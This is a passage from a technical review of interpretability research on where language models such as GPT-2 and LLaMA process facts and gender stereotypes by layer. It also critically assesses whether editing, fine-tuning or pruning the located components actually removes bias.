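This supports relative depth as a rough guide within a model family. But a particular head or neuron may have different effects in the two models even if the vectors are similar. The test also covers only one pair of models, which share a vocabulary.

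Relative depth works less well for the gender study. In GPT-2 models of every size, the strongest neurons are in the embedding and the first layer. The first layer is at a relative depth of 0.17 in the distilled model and 0.02 in GPT-2 XL, so the absolute layer number is more stable for these neurons. Even for the attention heads, the strongest layers have almost the same layer numbers in GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL.

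Differences between model families add to the problem. Finlayson and colleagues looked for the layer where neuron overlap between sentence structures best matched their grammatical similarity. This was layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium (relative depth 0.88), 15 of 18 in Transformer-XL (0.83) and 8 of 12 in XLNet (0.67).

A "layer" may not be the same unit in different architectures. Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks and Pythia-2.8b has 32 layers, because each transformer layer contains two blocks. Layer 46 of Mamba is at a relative depth of 0.72, but it doesn't necessarily correspond to the same stage of processing as a transformer layer at that depth.

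### The upper half of deep models

Csordás and colleagues also studied what the upper layers contribute in larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time at earlier words and measured the effect on later words. Skipping a layer in the upper half made little difference, except for a few layers at the very top. The upper layers did matter for the model's prediction at the same position.

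Heads in the upper half may still be important. A late head can read information that a lower layer wrote at an earlier word, as the agreement head in pythia-1b does. Skipping the layers in between would leave that information in place.

In another test, which comes closer to a layer profile, they replaced a word's vector after a given layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an average vector, which removes the word's specific content. In an arithmetic example, replacements up to about the middle of the model changed the answer, and later ones had little effect. The result was less clear for a question that required two steps of reasoning.

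Harder problems did not shift the important layers upwards. Csordás and colleagues calculated a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later words:

depth score = Σ (layer number × effect of layer) / Σ (effect of layer)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If layers 10 and 20 had effects of 3 and 1 and all others had none, the score would be (30 + 20) / 4 = 12.5. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in a factual question. The amount of processing a task needs is therefore unlikely to explain differences in depth between easy and hard versions of the same task, but it may explain differences between kinds of task.

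### Which results extend to newer models

The early site for facts has the broadest support. Choe and colleagues found it in Llama and Qwen models from 2024 and in DeepSeek's distilled models from 2025. The newest model studied for agreement is Gemma 2B, from 2024. Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of the layers also plays a weaker role in Qwen 3, from 2025.

The evidence for the gender results is older. The sharp early peak for single neurons and the strong effects of lower-middle-layer heads both come from GPT-2, and the five additional models also date from 2018 and 2019. None of the comparisons above includes either measurement on a newer model. The closest match for the neuron result is from 2026, when You and colleagues reported that gender-specific neurons cluster in the earliest layers of two open models. The head result has no comparable follow-up among these studies,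 since Chintam and colleagues also used GPT-2 small.

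## What the profiles show about stereotypes, and whether they help remove them

The results for GPT-2 suggest that gender bias begins in the lowest layers, which associate "nurse" with women as soon as the model processes the word, and that attention heads further up apply this association when the model predicts a pronoun or determines whom it refers to. If this is right, developers might be able to remove stereotypes by changing a few components in known layers.

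Some later work fits this account. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They added noise to the embeddings of sentences such as "The nurse is crying because" and restored MLP or attention outputs ten layers at a time. MLP outputs mattered most in the bottom layers at the occupation word, and attention outputs mattered most in the top layers at the last word. Restoring the whole vector in the bottom layers had little effect if the MLP blocks stayed noisy, so the early effect seems to depend largely on these blocks.

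### Stereotypes and gender in general

The neuron experiment on GPT-2 doesn't separate stereotypes from gender in general, because "man" is male by definition. Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses and gave "he" and "she" equal odds after "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" would still raise the odds of "he" over "she" from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1. On a log scale, that is 57% of the effect in the original example (2.57 of 4.54).

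The neurons with the largest indirect effects may therefore carry gender information of any kind. This would also fit the finding that the gender-neutral replacement "person" did not produce the same early peak.

The experiment on attention heads has less of this problem. Neither "nurse" nor "farmer" is gendered by definition, so a head that links "she" to the nurse and "he" to the farmer is probably using a stereotype. But the same head might also link "she" to the woman in a sentence about a woman and a man. It would then be a general mechanism for matching pronouns to people, and disabling it would make the model worse at understanding ordinary sentences.

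Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing two other word changes. Replacing "nurse" with "mechanic" changes the stereotype, but neither word specifies a gender. Replacing "actress" with "actor" changes the gender given by the word's definition while keeping the job the same. Researchers could rank the neurons by their indirect effects for many pairs of each kind. If the same neurons ranked highest for both kinds, the model would be storing the stereotype as part of its general representation of gender. If the rankings differed, some neurons would be specific to stereotypes and would make better targets for removing them.

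### Two studies that come close

Prakash and Lee ran half of this comparison in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*. They saved the MLP outputs for "wrestler" and "nanny", then copied them into prompts about professions with the opposite stereotype. Patching layers 1 to 5 at the profession word reversed the model's preferred pronoun in 75% of cases in LLaMA-3-8B and 73% in Mistral-7B, but less often in LLaMA-2-7B. Neither "wrestler" nor "nanny" is male or female by definition, so early MLP blocks can evidently carry a stereotype.

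The patch might have turned one profession into another, so Prakash and Lee had each model continue 20 prompts where the pronoun had switched. The continuations clearly kept the original profession in 40% of cases for LLaMA-3-8B, 55% for Mistral-7B and 75% for LLaMA-2-7B. The patch therefore doesn't always erase the profession, but it may well change more than gender. Their word lists contain no pairs such as "actress" and "actor", so the experiment can't show whether the same blocks carry gender when it is part of a word's definition.

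Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, compared the two kinds of gender statistically. They used the same ratings of professions as Vig and colleagues and fitted this equation to the predictions of Meta's LLaMA models:

p(he) − p(she) = a × stereotype rating + b × definition rating + c

The coefficient a measures how strongly the prediction depends on the stereotype rating among words with the same definition rating, and b measures how strongly it depends on the definition rating among words with the same stereotype rating. In LLaMA 7B, a is 0.235, b is 0.320 and the constant c is 0.072. "Lifeguard" has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a definition rating of 0, so the equation predicts that "he" is about 21 percentage points more likely than "she" (0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 ≈ 0.21).

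Limisiewicz and colleagues then added noise to the profession, restored one MLP output at a time, and fitted the equation again for each layer and position. The fit was best in layers 0 to 5 at the profession and in layers 18 to 25 of 32 at the last word. The later site appeared to carry less information about the gender a word has by definition. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that the early layers are not specific to stereotypes.

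They therefore applied their edit, DAMA, to the upper layers. DAMA removes the directions most closely associated with pronoun choice from the MLP outputs. In LLaMA 7B, they edited layers 21 to 29. The table shows the two coefficients before and after the edit.

| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Reduction | Definition coefficient | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | about 100% | 0.320 → 0.038 | 88% |
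| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 45% | 0.351 → 0.222 | 37% |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 60% | 0.343 → 0.172 | 50% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 26% | 0.316 → 0.251 | 21% |

In every model, the edit weakened the gender that words carry by definition almost as much as it weakened the stereotype. The edited 7B model has little preference left for "she" after a word such as "actress", so it has lost correct knowledge along with the bias. A narrower edit might remove the bias and keep the knowledge, but choosing the layers with less definitional gender was not enough to do this.

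### What changes when a model is debiased

Another way to test the early layers is to debias a model by other means and see which parts change. Jeoung and Diesner (2022) did this with GPT-2 small and BERT in *What Changed?*. One of their debiasing methods continues training on text with gendered words swapped, and the other trains with a higher dropout rate. They also fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments, the only downstream task they tested.

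The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers, counting the word embeddings as a layer. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the associations behind gender bias may originate there, and that these layers may be crucial for removing the bias.

However, the effects were also largest in these layers before debiasing, so the early layers would show the largest change even if debiasing had weakened every layer by the same proportion. For example, if an early neuron has an effect of 0.04 and a later one has an effect of 0.01, halving both lowers the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.005. Dividing each change by the original effect would give a fairer comparison.

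When Jeoung and Diesner debiased the model, its total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped words and to 1.86 with dropout. It fell to 0.12 when they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments without any debiasing. They suggest that fine-tuning may act as an additional form of debiasing, but the model may instead have lost most of its sensitivity to gender, since Vig and colleagues measured the same total effect in GPT-2 with random weights. A fair model should still respond strongly when "man" replaces "nurse".

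(The absolute values need some caution, because the overall average of 2.87 is lower than the averages for both male and female professions, which are 3.96 and 30.23.)

The attention heads were less consistent than the neurons. The strongest heads were in layer 0 in ordinary GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped words, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. Jeoung and Diesner based this comparison on only the top three heads and a single pair of sentences, so it is weak evidence about where the important heads usually are. The comparison does not support the idea that debiasing mainly affects heads in the lower-middle layers.

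It is also unclear how well the debiasing worked. Training GPT-2 on swapped words lowered its score from 56.9 to 55.0 on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of more and less stereotypical sentences where 50 means no preference. But the measured bias rose from almost zero to 0.86 on one test of associations between names and attributes.

### Tuning only the selected heads

Chintam and colleagues tested whether the late heads they had located in GPT-2 small were useful targets. They fine-tuned different parts of the model on about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

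The table shows the average results. Each of the three bias scores is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.50 means no preference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Parts tuned | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
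| All attention layers | 28.22 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 27.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

On CrowS-Pairs, tuning the selected heads reduced bias, but tuning the same number of random heads did not. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. However, most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, while the random ones could come from anywhere else in the model. Choosing random heads from the last four layers would be a better control, because it would show whether the individual heads matter or only their depth.

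On Winobias, however, tuning the selected heads made no significant difference, while tuning all of the last four attention layers or the whole model did. This also fits poorly with Vig and colleagues' finding that the strongest heads for Winobias were in layers 4 and 5, although the two studies scored the sentences differently.

Chintam and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in the kind of bias each dataset measures. Another possible reason is that they located the heads using the Professions prompts, and those heads may matter less for sentences with two people.

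Selecting heads did not reduce the damage to language modelling either. Perplexity rose by about 17% whether the researchers tuned selected or random heads, compared with 44% when they tuned the whole model. The smaller increase therefore comes from tuning fewer parameters rather than from the choice of heads. The benefits were modest, since the best models still preferred the stereotypical pronoun on 81% of the Professions prompts.

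### Why tracing may not show where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that a layer's indirect effect barely predicts whether editing that layer will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country where a university is located. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and measured how much restoring the MLP outputs around each layer helped the model recover the correct answer.

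They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, to insert a false answer at different layers. They measured the success of each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer:

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98 ≈ 0.90. The correlation between edit success and the strength of the fact's effect was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero in most layers. It should be positive if tracing identified the best layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

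This result partly reflects how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

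They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in others. For example, if layers 4 to 8 add "France" to the vector for "Paris", a strong enough change in layer 12 could still make the model answer "Italy". So a fact could be easy to change in a layer that normally contributes little to it.

One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that tracing shows where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, and its results can be correct even if another layer is a better place to edit. They also credit tracing with revealing the importance of MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

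*Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) accepts Hase and colleagues' result but argues that the type of task matters, because factual recall was localised in its experiments while associative reasoning was distributed. Location could therefore be more useful for some tasks than for others. This argument does not directly answer the objection, though, because Hase and colleagues tested factual recall, the supposedly localised case.

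In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that such edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. On this view, reducing bias by editing a layer would not confirm that the stereotype was stored there.

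Hase and colleagues tested facts in only two models, so their result may not apply to stereotypes. But work on gender bias gives some reason to think it might. Limisiewicz and colleagues found an early and a late site and edited the upper layers. Cai and colleagues also found early and late sites, but edited the bottom MLP blocks. Their method looks for a new matrix W that minimises

‖W E − V*‖² + ‖W P − V₁‖²

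Here E contains vectors for occupation words, and V* contains the desired outputs without gender bias. P contains vectors for other words, and V₁ contains their existing outputs. The first term removes the bias, and the second preserves the outputs for the other words.

Both teams report less bias after their edits. They used different models and methods, so this is not a controlled comparison of early and late layers. But the results fit the idea that an edit can work in many places, so neither result shows that the chosen layers were better than others.

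### Other targets in newer models

Prakash and Lee compared the early and later stages within the same models by fine-tuning either the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 4 or 100 attention heads that seemed to copy the bias to later words. The training text had its gender words swapped. In LLaMA-3-8B, tuning the MLP blocks lowered the share of stereotypical answers on their Professions prompts only from 1.00 to 0.99, while tuning the heads lowered it to 0.65. In Mistral-7B, both methods worked about equally well (0.68 and 0.69), and in LLaMA-2-7B, neither worked.

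Patching the early MLP blocks reversed the pronoun about equally often in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but tuning those blocks worked in only one of the two models, so patching did not predict which blocks would respond to fine-tuning. The study has no control with random components, so it also cannot show that the located heads were better than others. The effect was spread over far more heads than in GPT-2. Patching up to 100 heads did not reverse the pronoun in any of the models, and in LLaMA-3-8B the researchers had to patch the attention outputs of about 15 layers to reverse it in 80% of cases.

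Ranking heads one at a time also ignores interactions between them, so Dasu et al. (2025) search over sets of heads when they prune a model for fairness.

In the most recent of these studies, *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tested two Llama-3.2 models and Salamandra-2B, a model with a strong focus on Spanish. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". For each hidden unit in the MLP blocks, they averaged its activation over all words in each prompt and took the absolute difference between the two averages. The final layer had the highest average difference in all 30 combinations of model, language and type of bias, whereas GPT-2's peak was in the early layers.

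This does not contradict the GPT-2 result, because the score measures differences in activation, not indirect effects. It includes final-layer activations at earlier words, which have no effect on the prediction. It also isn't adjusted for how large a layer's activations usually are, so a layer may score higher only because its activations are larger.

To test whether the high-scoring neurons matter, Martra and colleagues zeroed as many as 40 of them. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions where a positive score means the model's answers lean towards the stereotype. On questions about religion that don't contain enough information to answer, zeroing five neurons in Llama-3.2-1B lowered the score from 5.33% to 3.67%, but zeroing 40 raised it to 6.67%. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing 20 lowered it from 6.00% to 1.50%.

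Martra and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the absolute value in their score, which selects both neurons that strengthen the stereotype and neurons that weaken it. This is plausible, but they did not try removing random neurons or neurons from other layers, so their experiments cannot show that removing the selected neurons was better than removing others.

They also conclude that bias and general abilities depend on separable circuits, because the smaller Llama model kept an average of 99.5% of its benchmark performance after 40 neurons were removed. But those are only 0.03% of the model's MLP neurons, and removing almost any other 40 might have done as little damage.

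Changing even a well-chosen part of a model may reduce bias only on the kind of prompt that researchers used to find that part. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, pruned language models to study racial bias and concluded that part of it is highly specific to context. They therefore expect general methods of removing bias to have limited success, and argue that some legal responsibility should fall on whoever deploys a model for a particular use.
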